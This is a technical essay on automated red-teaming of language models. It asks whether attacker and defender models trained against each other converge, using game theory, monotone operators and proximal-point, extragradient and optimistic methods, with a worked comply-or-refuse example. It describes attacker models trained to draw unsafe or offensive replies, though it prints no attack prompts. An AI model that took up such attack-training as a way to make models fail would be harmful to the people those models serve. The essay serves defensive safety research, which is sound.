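# Does attacker-defender self-play converge? Proximal-point methods, monotone games and automated red-teaming

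## The red-teaming game and the convergence theorem

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before hostile users do. For a language model, the attack is a prompt, and the failure is an answer or action that the developer wants to prevent, such as giving dangerous advice or leaking private data. At first, people wrote these prompts by hand. Automated red-teaming uses a second language model to write them. In its newest form, the two models train together. The attacker learns to write prompts that cause failures, the defender learns to answer them safely, and a judge (a third model or a program) scores each exchange to provide the rewards. This is self-play, in which learners train by playing games against each other. The learners can be two models or one model in both roles.

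An attacker and a defender trained against each other may approach a state in which neither can improve, or they may cycle, with the defender fixing one weakness while an older one reopens. The difference matters because the developer ships the defender that exists when training stops. The proximal-point method, a classical algorithm, provably converges in every game that satisfies a condition called monotonicity. No attacker-defender training system in the literature appears to have such a proof, so the open question is how close existing systems come to meeting the theorem's premises.

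### From a fixed target to a moving one

Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind set up the basic arrangement in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One copy of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, wrote questions for a chatbot built on another copy, and a classifier estimated whether each reply was offensive. Half a million questions from the untrained attacker drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time (18,444 replies). The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the offensiveness of the reply. A penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, kept the attacker near its starting behaviour. At the weakest penalty they tried, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that produce the failure sought) passed 40%. Much of that gain came from the attacker repeating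 one successful pattern, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

The chatbot in that experiment never changed, so the attacker could treat it as part of a fixed environment and use standard reinforcement learning methods. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this approach is correct for a frozen opponent but fails when the opponent is also learning. A prompt that once earned a high reward may later earn nothing because the defender has trained on it.

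Developers have reasons to take on the harder problem. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the older method of attacking a static model and then patching it, because attackers overfit to obsolete weaknesses and defenders stay behind. OpenAI has done such joint training at the largest scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker alongside a population of defenders, and they report that OpenAI has used precursors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, calls joint training challenging because it must optimise several properties of both models at once.

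### The single-turn game

The smallest useful version of the game has one exchange. The attacker draws a prompt x from a probability distribution ρ over prompts. The defender reads x and draws an answer y from its policy π(·|x), a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. The judge returns a score r(x, y), which is higher the better the answer. The value of the game for a given pair of strategies is the expected score:

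V(ρ, π) = the sum, over all prompts x and answers y, of ρ(x) · π(y|x) · r(x, y).

The defender tries to maximize V and the attacker tries to minimize it. One player's gain equals the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues start from the same objective, with scores between −1 and 1. With a cruder judge that scores acceptable answers 1 and failures 0, V is one minus the attack success rate.

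A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (ρ⋆, π⋆) from which neither player gains by changing alone. In this game that means

V(ρ⋆, π) ≤ V(ρ⋆, π⋆) ≤ V(ρ, π⋆) for every ρ and every π.

The right-hand inequality is the one that matters to a developer, because it means no choice of prompts can push the expected score against π⋆ below the equilibrium value. Liu and colleagues derive a safety guarantee from it. Suppose the judge scores a plain refusal as zero and an unsafe answer as negative. A defender can then ensure a score of zero by refusing everything, so the equilibrium value is at least zero. If some prompt still drew a negative expected score from π⋆, the attacker could do better by switching to it, which contradicts equilibrium. The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy and applies only to a defender that has reached the equilibrium.

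Exploitability measures the distance from that state in the currency of the game. It is the total that the two players could gain by each switching to a best response:

[max over π' of V(ρ, π')] − [min over ρ' of V(ρ', π)].

Neither player's possible gain can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly at equilibrium, when neither can gain. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this sum the total gap or duality gap in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. Nobody can compute it exactly for language models, because that would require finding the best possible attack. Testing a fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could gain, so exploitability can be high even when few of those attacks succeed.

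In the single-turn game, a defender with a tabular policy can treat each prompt as a separate problem. Such a policy has a separate probability distribution over answers for each prompt, with no network linking them. The best answer to x is the one with the highest r(x, y), no matter how often the attacker sends x. Gradient steps therefore improve the defender on the prompts it meets without changing its answers to other prompts, and training does not cycle.

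Self-play can circle only if the defender's answers are linked, and hidden information can link them. A harmless user and a malicious one may send the same words, so the defender must answer both alike, while the judge scores the answer by the user's intent. If the attacker may play either user, its best choice depends on how often the defender refuses, and the defender's best refusal rate depends on how often the attacker plays each user. A neural network links answers in a different way. It uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step on one prompt shifts its answers to others.

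The game also tends to have many equilibria. Suppose the best possible answer to prompt A scores 0.2 and the best possible answer to prompt B scores 1. At equilibrium, the attacker always sends A, and the defender must answer it as well as it can. The defender's answer to B only has to score at least 0.2, since the attacker would otherwise switch to B, so a mediocre answer to B is consistent with equilibrium. Convergence to an equilibrium therefore guarantees the best possible worst-case score, but guarantees little about answers to prompts that the attacker has no reason to send.

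### Why the last iterate matters

Training produces one pair of strategies per step. The last iterate is the pair at the final step. The average iterate is the pair obtained by averaging each player's action probabilities over all steps. Classical theory gives strong results for the average iterate but weak ones for the last iterate.

The results for averages come from bounding each player's regret, which is how much more the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned over T steps than the player did. Cai and colleagues generalise a classical result to prove that the exploitability of the average iterate equals the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T. Standard learning algorithms keep regret to the order of √T, so the exploitability of the average shrinks like 1/√T. The argument requires V to be linear in each player's probabilities, so that playing the average of ten policies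 earns the average of what the ten would have earned.

None of this guarantees that the last iterate converges. If two players in rock-paper-scissors both cycle through rock, paper and scissors, each has an average strategy of one third on each action, which is the equilibrium. But at every step each player uses a pure strategy, which a best response beats every time. Real algorithms can behave similarly. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a 2018 result about multiplicative weights, a standard rule that raises the probability of each action in proportion to its recent success. When both players of a zero-sum matrix game use this rule, play repeatedly returns near earlier positions and does not converge.

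A developer cannot simply ignore the circling and ship the average, because an average of neural networks is harder to deploy than a final checkpoint. Averaging their weights does not generally work. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) explains that a network computes the same function after its hidden units are reordered, so two networks with very different weights can behave alike, and the mean of their weights can behave like neither. For example, let σ(t) be t for positive t and zero otherwise, and let a network with two hidden units compute σ(x) − σ(−x), which equals x. Its input weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are (1, −1). Swapping the two units changes both sets of weights to (−1, 1) but leaves the function the same. The average of the two networks has all zero weights and returns 0 for every input. Weight averaging can work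 when the networks stay in the same local region of weight space, but a long adversarial run does not guarantee that they will.

The developer can instead use a mixture, storing the defender from every step and drawing one at random for each conversation. This reproduces the average policy exactly in the single-turn game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, note that this requires enormous storage and computation, and they list last-iterate convergence first among their conditions for using such game-solving methods with language models. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) observes that poor early strategies keep influencing the average long after the learner has abandoned them, so an early, weak defender in the mixture still answers its share of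 the prompts.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) sets out to connect theory and practice, but its guarantee for fine-tuning language models by self-play applies to the average iterate, while practitioners evaluate the last model. The paper acknowledges this and leaves last-iterate convergence to future work because it would take stronger assumptions. Cai and colleagues give a general way to convert average-iterate guarantees into last-iterate ones for games whose payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. Their method builds a new learning process whose current strategies are the averages of an old one's. The players must therefore be able to adopt an average of their earlier strategies, which neural networks cannot do.

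### Monotone operators

A last-iterate guarantee therefore has to come from the way the players move. The natural object to study is the pair of directions in which the players would each adjust. Let a stand for the attacker's variables and d for the defender's, and let z = (a, d) be the two together. In policy space, where probabilities describe each player, a is ρ and d is π. In parameter space a and d are network weights. Write g(z) for the gradient of V with respect to a, and h(z) for the gradient with respect to d. The attacker's loss is V and the defender's loss is −V, so the game operator, which stacks each player's gradient of its own loss with respect to its own variables, is

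F(z) = (g(z), −h(z)).

The operator is monotone if, for any two points z and z',

⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩ ≥ 0,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. It is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if the left-hand side is always at least μ‖z − z'‖². With a single player, F is the gradient of one loss function and monotonicity is the same thing as convexity. With two players there is a useful picture in terms of training runs. Start two runs from different points and let both follow −F in infinitely small steps. Monotonicity means that the distance between them never grows, and strong monotonicity means that it shrinks at an exponential rate.

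Every differentiable zero-sum game has a monotone operator when V is convex in the minimiser's variables and concave in the maximiser's. The proof takes four inequalities. A convex function lies above its tangents, so convexity in a gives

⟨g(z), a − a'⟩ ≥ V(a, d) − V(a', d)

⟨−g(z'), a − a'⟩ ≥ V(a', d') − V(a, d').

A concave function lies below its tangents, so concavity in d gives

⟨−h(z), d − d'⟩ ≥ V(a, d') − V(a, d)

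⟨h(z'), d − d'⟩ ≥ V(a', d) − V(a', d').

When all four inequalities are added, the left-hand sides sum to ⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩ and the right-hand sides sum to zero, because each value of V appears once with each sign. If V has curvature of at least μ in both directions, the same steps give strong monotonicity with constant μ. *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) states this stronger version as a lemma.

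The single-turn red-teaming game in policy space passes the test because V is linear in ρ when π is fixed and linear in π when ρ is fixed, and a linear function is both convex and concave. Linearity also turns all four inequalities into equalities, so the inner product is exactly zero for every pair of points, and the game is monotone but nowhere strongly monotone. Away from the edges of the strategy sets, infinitesimal training stays at a constant distance from an equilibrium, while an ordinary gradient step of finite size follows a tangent to the circle and so moves farther away.

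### The proximal-point step

The proximal-point method changes where the players evaluate their gradients. From the current point z it moves to the point z' that satisfies

z' = z − ηF(z'), or equivalently z' = (I + ηF)⁻¹(z),

where I is the identity map and η > 0 is the step size. An ordinary gradient step would use F(z), the directions at the old point. Here both players use the directions that hold at the point where they will land. That makes the step an equation to solve, and the equation has a natural reading as a game. Its solution is the equilibrium of

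min over a, max over d, of V(a, d) + (1/2η)‖a − a_old‖² − (1/2η)‖d − d_old‖²,

in which each player pays a penalty, with weight 1/(2η), for moving away from its current position. Setting the two gradients to zero returns the equation above. The penalty adds curvature of 1/η in each player's variables, so when F is monotone the penalised game is strongly monotone and has exactly one solution. A small η keeps the players close to where they were, and a large η comes near to solving the original game in one go.

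A penalty's anchor is the point it keeps training close to. In the proximal-point method, the anchor moves to the new current point after each step. Once the method stops moving, z' = z, so the penalty is zero and the equation reduces to F(z) = 0. The point where it stops therefore solves the original game. Perez and colleagues instead used a fixed anchor, holding their attacker near its initial distribution throughout training, and most reinforcement learning of language models does something similar with KL divergence. In a game, a penalty with a fixed anchor can give strong monotonicity and fast convergence, but Cai and colleagues note that the method then converges to a solution of the modified game.

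The proof that the proximal-point step never moves away from a solution is short. Let z⋆ be a solution with F(z⋆) = 0. Since z = z' + ηF(z'),

‖z − z⋆‖² = ‖z' − z⋆‖² + 2η⟨F(z'), z' − z⋆⟩ + η²‖F(z')‖².

Monotonicity, applied to z' and z⋆, makes the middle term non-negative. The last term equals ‖z − z'‖². Hence

‖z' − z⋆‖² ≤ ‖z − z⋆‖² − ‖z − z'‖².

Each step reduces the squared distance to every solution by at least the squared length of the step, which rules out circling. The squared step lengths therefore sum to at most the initial squared distance, so the steps shrink to zero, and so does F, which equals the step divided by η. The sequence is bounded, so it has a limit point, and F is zero there. That limit point is therefore a solution, and since the distance to it never increases, the whole sequence converges to it.

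With strong monotonicity the method also has a guaranteed speed. Take the inner product of z − z⋆ = (z' − z⋆) + ηF(z') with z' − z⋆:

⟨z − z⋆, z' − z⋆⟩ = ‖z' − z⋆‖² + η⟨F(z'), z' − z⋆⟩ ≥ (1 + ημ)‖z' − z⋆‖².

The left-hand side is at most ‖z − z⋆‖ · ‖z' − z⋆‖, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Dividing by ‖z' − z⋆‖ leaves

‖z' − z⋆‖ ≤ ‖z − z⋆‖ / (1 + ημ).

With ημ = 1 every step at least halves the distance, and ten steps reduce it by a factor of more than a thousand.

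In policy space, probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to one, so F may be nonzero at an equilibrium. We can handle this by adding to F the normal cone of the strategy set, which is zero in the interior and consists of the outward-pointing directions at the boundary. The enlarged operator is also monotone, its zeros are the equilibria of the constrained convex-concave game, and both proofs still hold with it in place of F. The squared distance in the penalty matters more because the proofs use it throughout, so a training method that penalises KL divergence needs a separate argument.

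### Origins, and steps that are only nearly right

Martinet (1970) introduced the approach in *Brève communication. Régularisation d'inéquations variationnelles par approximations successives*. In *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm*, Rockafellar (1976) credits Martinet with proving convergence for exact steps of constant size in some cases, including monotone problems over a bounded set. Rockafellar extended the convergence result to every maximal monotone operator, meaning a monotone operator that no larger one contains, and allowed step sizes to vary as long as they are bounded away from zero. A continuous monotone F on a closed convex strategy set meets this condition once the set's normal cone is added to it. Rockafellar also applied the method to saddle-point problems, the class that includes the red-teaming game.

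The part of the 1976 paper that matters most for machine learning is its tolerance for error. An exact proximal step requires the exact equilibrium of the penalised game, which no training run delivers. Rockafellar showed that convergence survives if the k-th step misses its exact target by at most εₖ and the errors have a finite sum:

ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … < ∞.

The proof relies on the errors having a finite sum. An exact step never increases the distance to a solution, so an inexact step increases it by at most εₖ, and all the errors together can increase it by only a finite amount. Errors that fall like 1/k² satisfy this condition, but errors that fall like 1/k do not, because their sum diverges. Rockafellar gives a counterexample to show that errors that merely tend to zero can be too large. When the solutions form an interval, every point in it is a fixed point of the exact method, so the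 method does not favor one solution over another. Errors of size 1/k can then move the iterate back and forth between the ends of the interval forever, in ever smaller steps. The two-prompt example above has such an interval of equilibria.

Rockafellar bounds the error without requiring the exact target to be known. The bound is η times the size of the gradient left over in the penalised game, and for unconstrained players that gradient is F(zₖ₊₁) + (zₖ₊₁ − zₖ)/η. A developer who kept this residual small enough for its sizes to have a finite sum over the run could certify that the steps were accurate enough. With sampled rewards, however, the residual is itself only an estimate. A fixed batch of sampled conversations produces noise of constant size, which breaks the finite-sum condition unless something shrinks the noise as training goes on.

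### The premises as a checklist

The theorem gives convergence of the last iterate, from any starting point, under three conditions.

1. **The operator is monotone**, in the same variables in which the players take their steps. A zero-sum game that is convex-concave in probabilities satisfies this in policy space and can lose it in network weights. If the two players' rewards do not sum to zero, the four-inequality proof no longer applies and one must examine F directly. A partial rescue exists for games that are monotone only near a solution: Rockafellar (2021), in *Advances in Convergence and Scope of the Proximal Point Algorithm*, proves convergence there for runs that start close enough and take care not to stray, while leaving open how to get close in the first place. Elsewhere the method can itself run into a cycle or diverge, as Grimmer and colleagues demonstrate by example.

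2. **A solution exists.** In policy space, with finitely many prompts and answers, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 supplies one. Network weights range over an unbounded space and come with no such assurance. Without convexity and concavity, moreover, a point where F is zero may fail to be an equilibrium: neither player gains from a small change to first order, but a larger change may pay.

3. **The players solve each penalised game accurately enough**, with errors that have a finite sum. This is the expensive condition, because every step of the method contains a whole game. Chen and colleagues object to nested optimisation of this kind for language models on grounds of cost: more inner gradient steps reduce the error and raise the bill. A system that takes one or two inner steps and moves on may still work well, but its convergence then needs a different proof.

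## A two-choice game in which the theorem holds

A small game shows how hidden information can make self-play cycle. The attacker sends either a disguised harmful request or its harmless look-alike. The defender complies or refuses without being able to tell which it received. The judge knows which request was sent, and scores +1 if the defender complies with the harmless request or refuses the harmful one, and −1 otherwise.

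Each player's mixed strategy is a single number between −1 and 1. Let a be the probability that the attacker sends the harmless request minus the probability that it sends the harmful one. Let b be the probability that the defender complies minus the probability that it refuses. The expected score is then V = ab, which the defender maximises and the attacker minimises. This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ.

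The attacker in this game is rewarded when the defender gives a harmful answer and also when it refuses needlessly. If only harmful answers were rewarded, the attacker would have no reason to send anything but harmful prompts, and the defender would learn to refuse them all.

The only equilibrium is a = b = 0, where both players mix evenly. If b is positive, an attacker that sends only harmful requests lowers the expected score to −b. If b is negative, an attacker that sends only harmless requests lowers it to b. The defender's worst expected score is therefore −|b|, and the exploitability of the pair (a, b) is |a| + |b|.

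The game operator is F(a, b) = (b, −a). Like the general single-turn game in policy space, it is monotone but not strongly monotone. The game has an equilibrium, and the proximal step has an exact formula, so the premises of the convergence theorem hold.

### Twenty steps from the same start

In a simultaneous gradient step of size η, each player reacts to the other's current strategy:

a' = a − ηb and b' = b + ηa.

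Squaring and adding shows that the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step, and the path spirals outward. When harmless requests dominate, the defender complies more, so the attacker shifts to harmful requests. The defender then starts refusing, and the attacker returns to harmless ones.

In a proximal-point step, each player reacts to the strategy that the other is about to adopt:

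a' = a − ηb' and b' = b + ηa'.

Solving the two equations gives a' = (a − ηb)/(1 + η²) and b' = (b + ηa)/(1 + η²). These are the gradient step's values divided by 1 + η². Since the gradient step multiplied the distance by √(1 + η²), this step divides it by the same factor.

The table gives the results of 20 steps with η = 0.5, starting from a = 0.1 and b = 0, where the exploitability is 0.1. It includes extragradient, a method that approximates the proximal step. No path reaches the bounds of −1 and 1 within 20 steps, so they don't affect the results.

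| Method | Update matrix (row for a; row for b) | Change in distance per step | Change in distance after 20 steps | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient | (1, −0.5); (0.5, 1) | × 1.118 | × 9.3 | 1.06 |
| Proximal point | (0.8, −0.4); (0.4, 0.8) | × 0.894 | × 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Extragradient | (0.75, −0.5); (0.5, 0.75) | × 0.901 | × 0.13 | 0.018 |

With gradient steps, the final defender's quality depends on when training stops. The defender complies with 35% of the prompts at step 10, 83% at step 17 and 57% at step 20. An attacker that sent only harmful requests would succeed at those rates.

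The strategies still do not converge if the players take turns. If the attacker moves first and the defender reacts to its new strategy, the update matrix has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.75). Its determinant is 1, and the quantity a² + b² − ab/2 never changes, so the pair stays on a fixed ellipse. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) cites several earlier papers that found, more generally, that alternating gradient steps cycle within a bounded region without converging or diverging.

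### Extragradient and optimistic gradient

The proximal step is easy here because two linear equations define it. In a larger game, each step is a game of its own. Korpelevich's extragradient method of 1976 replaces that inner game with one trial step. The players compute an ordinary gradient step, measure the gradients at the point where it would take them, return to the start, and then move using the gradients they measured:

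z̃ = z − ηF(z), then z' = z − ηF(z̃).

The trial point z̃ stands in for the unknown landing point of the proximal step. Write F(z) = Az, where A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For η below 1, the proximal update is a geometric series:

(I + ηA)⁻¹ = I − ηA + (ηA)² − (ηA)³ + …

A gradient step keeps the first two terms and extragradient keeps the first three. Since A² = −I, the third term subtracts η² from each diagonal entry of the gradient matrix, which turns the spiral inward at η = 0.5.

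The optimistic gradient method, which Popov introduced in 1980, estimates the future gradient without a trial step. It assumes that the gradient will change over the next step as it did over the last one, which gives

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η[2F(zₖ) − F(zₖ₋₁)].

The method can store the old gradient, so it needs only one new evaluation per step, while extragradient needs two. In language-model training, where each evaluation requires a batch of conversations, this would halve the number of conversations needed per step.

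Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, prove that both methods match the proximal step up to an error of smaller order than η². This result holds for any smooth game, monotone or not, so it does not guarantee convergence by itself. In V = ab, an extragradient step differs from the exact proximal step by about 0.11 times the current distance from equilibrium. That distance shrinks geometrically, so the errors have a finite sum, as Rockafellar's theorem requires. For a gradient step, the error is 0.22 times the distance, which keeps growing, so the errors do not have a finite sum.

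The optimistic and extragradient methods closely resemble the proximal method only when η is small. At η = 0.1, all three methods reduce the distance to equilibrium by about 0.5% per step in the long run. At η = 0.5, the optimistic method first moves slightly away from equilibrium, but after 20 steps it has cut the distance to 1.5% of its starting value, well ahead of the exact proximal method. In this game, however, the optimistic method stops converging at η = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and extragradient stops at η = 1. The proximal method converges for every positive η, and faster as η grows. In an experiment on a ten-dimensional game, Mokhtari and colleagues tuned the step sizes of both approximations, and the proximal method still converged fastest.

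The same limit appears in regret matching, a general method for learning to play games. Each player keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned, and plays actions in proportion to the positive totals. The basic version can cycle. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) analyses an optimistic version that sets its own step size. Near an equilibrium, this version is stable up to an effective step size of 1/√3, and at best it multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by 1/√2 per step. Both figures match those for the optimistic gradient method in V = ab. If the players take turns, the limit rises to 2/3. All these limits are relative to how strongly the players interact, so doubling the judge's scores would halve the largest safe step.

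### How fast the last iterate converges

The convergence theorem gives no speed for games that are monotone but not strongly monotone, but later work does. *Optimal Nonergodic Sublinear Convergence Rate of Proximal Point Algorithm* (Gu and Yang, 2019) gives the exact worst-case rate for the proximal method. Golowich and colleagues did the corresponding work for extragradient in games with unbounded strategies. For games with bounded strategies, *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) credits the best rate for these methods to two 2022 papers, one by Yang Cai and co-authors and one by Gorbunov and colleagues.

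In the table, N is the number of steps and c is a positive constant. "Invertible bilinear" means V = aᵀBd, where a and d are vectors and B is a square, invertible matrix. F is Lipschitz if it changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. The condition number κ is L/μ for strongly monotone games, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of BᵀB for bilinear ones.

| Method | Conditions | Measure of error | Last-iterate rate | Source |
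|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal point | Maximal monotone, a solution exists, exact steps of constant size | Squared length of the next step, divided by squared initial distance | At most about 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718 | Gu and Yang |
| Proximal point | Invertible bilinear, or strongly monotone | Squared distance to the solution | Shrinks by a constant factor per step | Mokhtari and colleagues |
| Extragradient | Monotone, no bounds, F and its derivative Lipschitz | Size of F, or exploitability against deviations within a fixed radius | Order 1/√N | Golowich and colleagues |
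| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | Smooth convex-concave game with bounded strategies | Exploitability | Order 1/√N | Cai and co-authors (2022), Gorbunov and colleagues (2022) |
| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | Invertible bilinear, or strongly monotone with F Lipschitz; small enough steps | Squared distance to the solution | Shrinks by about 1 − c/κ per step | Mokhtari and colleagues |

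Both the slow and the fast rates apply to the game V = ab, because the slow rates must hold for all games at once. Gu and Yang's worst case uses the same operator, a rotation in two dimensions, with a step of 1/√N. For N = 20 that step is 0.22, and 61% of the initial distance remains after 20 steps of the proximal method. With any fixed step the distance shrinks geometrically, but for each N some step size makes progress this slow. Golowich and colleagues' lower bound for extragradient also comes from bilinear games. Both results cover games in which the players interact weakly, which produces a slow spiral.

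The measure of error matters too. In V = ab, the size of F equals the distance to equilibrium, and exploitability lies between 1 and √2 times that distance, so the three agree to within a factor of √2. The expected score is less reliable because it equals its equilibrium value of 0 whenever a or b is 0. This includes a = 0 and b = 1, where the defender complies with everything and exploitability is 1. *Convergence Rate of $\mathcal{O}(1/k)$ for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the value of the game at the proximal method's average iterate approaches the equilibrium value at rate 1/k after k steps. That result does not bound the error of the last iterate or, by itself, exploitability. Because the score can match its equilibrium value away from equilibrium, a steady attack success rate during training is weak evidence that the players have settled.

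Faster rates than these are possible. Fasoulakis and colleagues describe 1/√N as the best rate that applies to every zero-sum matrix game, but *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) cites accelerated methods that achieve 1/N in all smooth monotone games. Geometric rates also exist for games with bounded strategies, though their constants depend on the payoffs. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove such a rate for a version of multiplicative weights, which fails to converge in its basic form. Their version adds a trial step, as extragradient does, and makes it much larger than the real step.

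The proofs also use smaller steps than this game requires. For V = ab, the theorems of Mokhtari and colleagues use a step of 0.35 for extragradient and 0.025 for the optimistic method. Neither theorem covers the step of 0.5 used above, so only the direct calculation shows that it works.

### When the players see only sampled scores

So far both players have known their exact gradients. In training they must estimate them from sampled conversations, and in this game the resulting noise does lasting damage. Suppose that each proximal step uses a gradient estimate with an independent, zero-mean error of total variance σ². If r is the expected squared distance from equilibrium, one step changes it to

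r' = (r + η²σ²)/(1 + η²).

The distance stops shrinking at r = σ², whatever the value of η. Smaller steps don't help, because they reduce the noise and the pull towards equilibrium by the same factor. They would help in a strongly monotone game, where the pull is proportional to η and the added squared error is proportional to η². Near the centre of V = ab, estimating both gradients from n conversations gives σ² of about 2/n. With 200 conversations per step, the players stay at a typical distance of 0.1 from equilibrium, which is where the 20-step example began.

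Getting closer requires larger batches or a different algorithm. Theorists call this problem bandit feedback. In each round, both players sample an action and see only a noisy score for the pair. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that if neither player sees the other's action, no method can guarantee that the last iterate's exploitability falls faster than t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds. Standard methods achieve t^(−1/2) for the average iterate.

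The proof uses a slightly altered game of matching pennies, in which one player's equilibrium strategy is always an even mix and the other's depends on a small unknown number ε in the payoffs. In red-teaming terms, the attacker is the first player and the defender is the second. When the attacker mixes evenly, complying and refusing give the defender the same average score whatever ε is, so the scores carry no information about ε. The defender can learn about ε only when the attacker deviates from equilibrium, and a deviation of δ provides information proportional to δ²ε² per round.

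If the method guarantees convergence at rate t^(−r), then δ is at most about t^(−r), and the information after T rounds adds up to about ε²T^(1−2r). The defender can detect ε only if it is larger than about T^(r−1/2). Its error is at least proportional to any ε it fails to detect, so r ≤ 1/2 − r, and r is at most 1/4. The limit for expected exploitability is slightly faster, t^(−1/3), because occasional rounds of bold exploration provide much information and add little to the average.

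*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reaches the t^(−1/4) rate with high probability at every round. The method adds a penalty that makes the game strongly monotone and whose weight shrinks like t^(−1/4). The penalty grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero, which keeps every action in play. This controls the noise, since a player that rarely tries an action has only a rough estimate of its payoff. The penalty works like a fixed anchor at the even mix, with a pull that gradually disappears.

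The players do much better if they can see each other's actions. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, prove that this restores a last-iterate rate of t^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, the players need 400 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.05 at that rate, compared with 160,000 at t^(−1/4). The algorithm estimates the payoff of every pair of actions and periodically solves the estimated game with a similar penalty. Exploration is still harder than in a one-player problem, because the players can only measure how exploitable a pair of strategies is by trying other pairs, which may be much worse. For example, a defender that refuses everything makes no visible mistakes until someone sends it a harmless request.

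Zhang improved the bound to about √(d/t), where d is the number of actions per player, and showed that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Zhang also points out that self-play provides the extra information, because the trainer can record both sides' actions. In the comply-or-refuse game, the trainer can record which request was harmful, even though the defender did not have that information when it answered.

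These results would be hard to apply directly to language models. Zhang's players use weighted averages of auxiliary strategies, which are hard to compute with neural networks, and Hait and colleagues solve a game whose payoff table has an entry for every pair of actions. A language model's actions are whole prompts or answers, so d is far too large for a bound of √(d/t) to guarantee anything within a feasible training run. To learn at a practical speed, a model has to generalise from the prompts it has seen to others.

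### A defender that can tell the prompts apart

The rotation in V = ab arises because the defender cannot tell the two requests apart. Game theorists call a set of situations that a player cannot distinguish an information set, and as Garrido-Merchán explains, a policy assigns one probability distribution to each such set. Both requests belong to the same set here, so the defender must use the same number, b, for both.

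Now let the defender recognise which request it has received. It has two numbers to choose, b₁ for the harmless request and b₂ for the harmful one, each again the probability of complying minus that of refusing. The expected score becomes

V = ½(1 + a)b₁ − ½(1 − a)b₂.

The derivative with respect to b₁ is (1 + a)/2, which is never negative, and the derivative with respect to b₂ is −(1 − a)/2, which is never positive. The attacker's mix therefore affects how fast the defender learns each answer, but not the direction of learning. Starting from a = 0.1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, with η = 0.5 and strategies cut off at −1 and 1, ordinary simultaneous gradient steps reach b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1 in five steps and stay there. The defender then scores 1 against every attacker, whereas the equilibrium value of the original game was 0.

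An imperfect signal about the request can be enough to stop the circling. Suppose the defender sees a signal that is correct 80% of the time. Following it is the defender's best policy as long as between 20% and 80% of the requests are harmless, and earns an expected score of 0.6 against any mix. Gradient updates from the same starting point settle on this policy in eight steps. The defender now has a reason to change its answers only if the attacker's share of harmless requests leaves that range, which in the original game was the single point a = 0.

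Even a defender that recognises every request may still circle, however, if shared weights link its answers.

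## The same game written in network weights

In the comply-or-refuse game, each player adjusted its probabilities directly. Training a language model instead adjusts its weights, which determine the probabilities. Rewriting the game in weights keeps the same strategies and payoffs but changes the game operator. The convergence theorem requires that operator to be monotone in the variables the players adjust.

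The smallest example gives each player one weight. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With two possible outputs, the difference between the probabilities is the hyperbolic tangent of half the difference between the scores. So let the attacker's weight s and the defender's weight t set

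a = tanh(s), b = tanh(t), V = tanh(s) tanh(t).

The function a = tanh(s) rises smoothly from −1 to 1, with slope 1 − a². The two players' gradients are both zero only at s = t = 0, the even mix, so the equilibrium is the same as before.

### Monotonicity fails almost everywhere

In the weights, the game operator is

F(s, t) = (b(1 − a²), −a(1 − b²)).

Its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, has the rows

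(−2ab(1 − a²), (1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and (−(1 − a²)(1 − b²), 2ab(1 − b²)).

A differentiable operator is monotone on a convex region exactly when the symmetric part of its Jacobian (the average of the Jacobian and its transpose) has no negative eigenvalue there. Here the off-diagonal entries cancel, leaving −2ab(1 − a²) and 2ab(1 − b²) on the diagonal. These have opposite signs wherever s and t are both nonzero, so one is negative. Such points lie arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, so a theorem that requires monotonicity only near the solution does not apply either.

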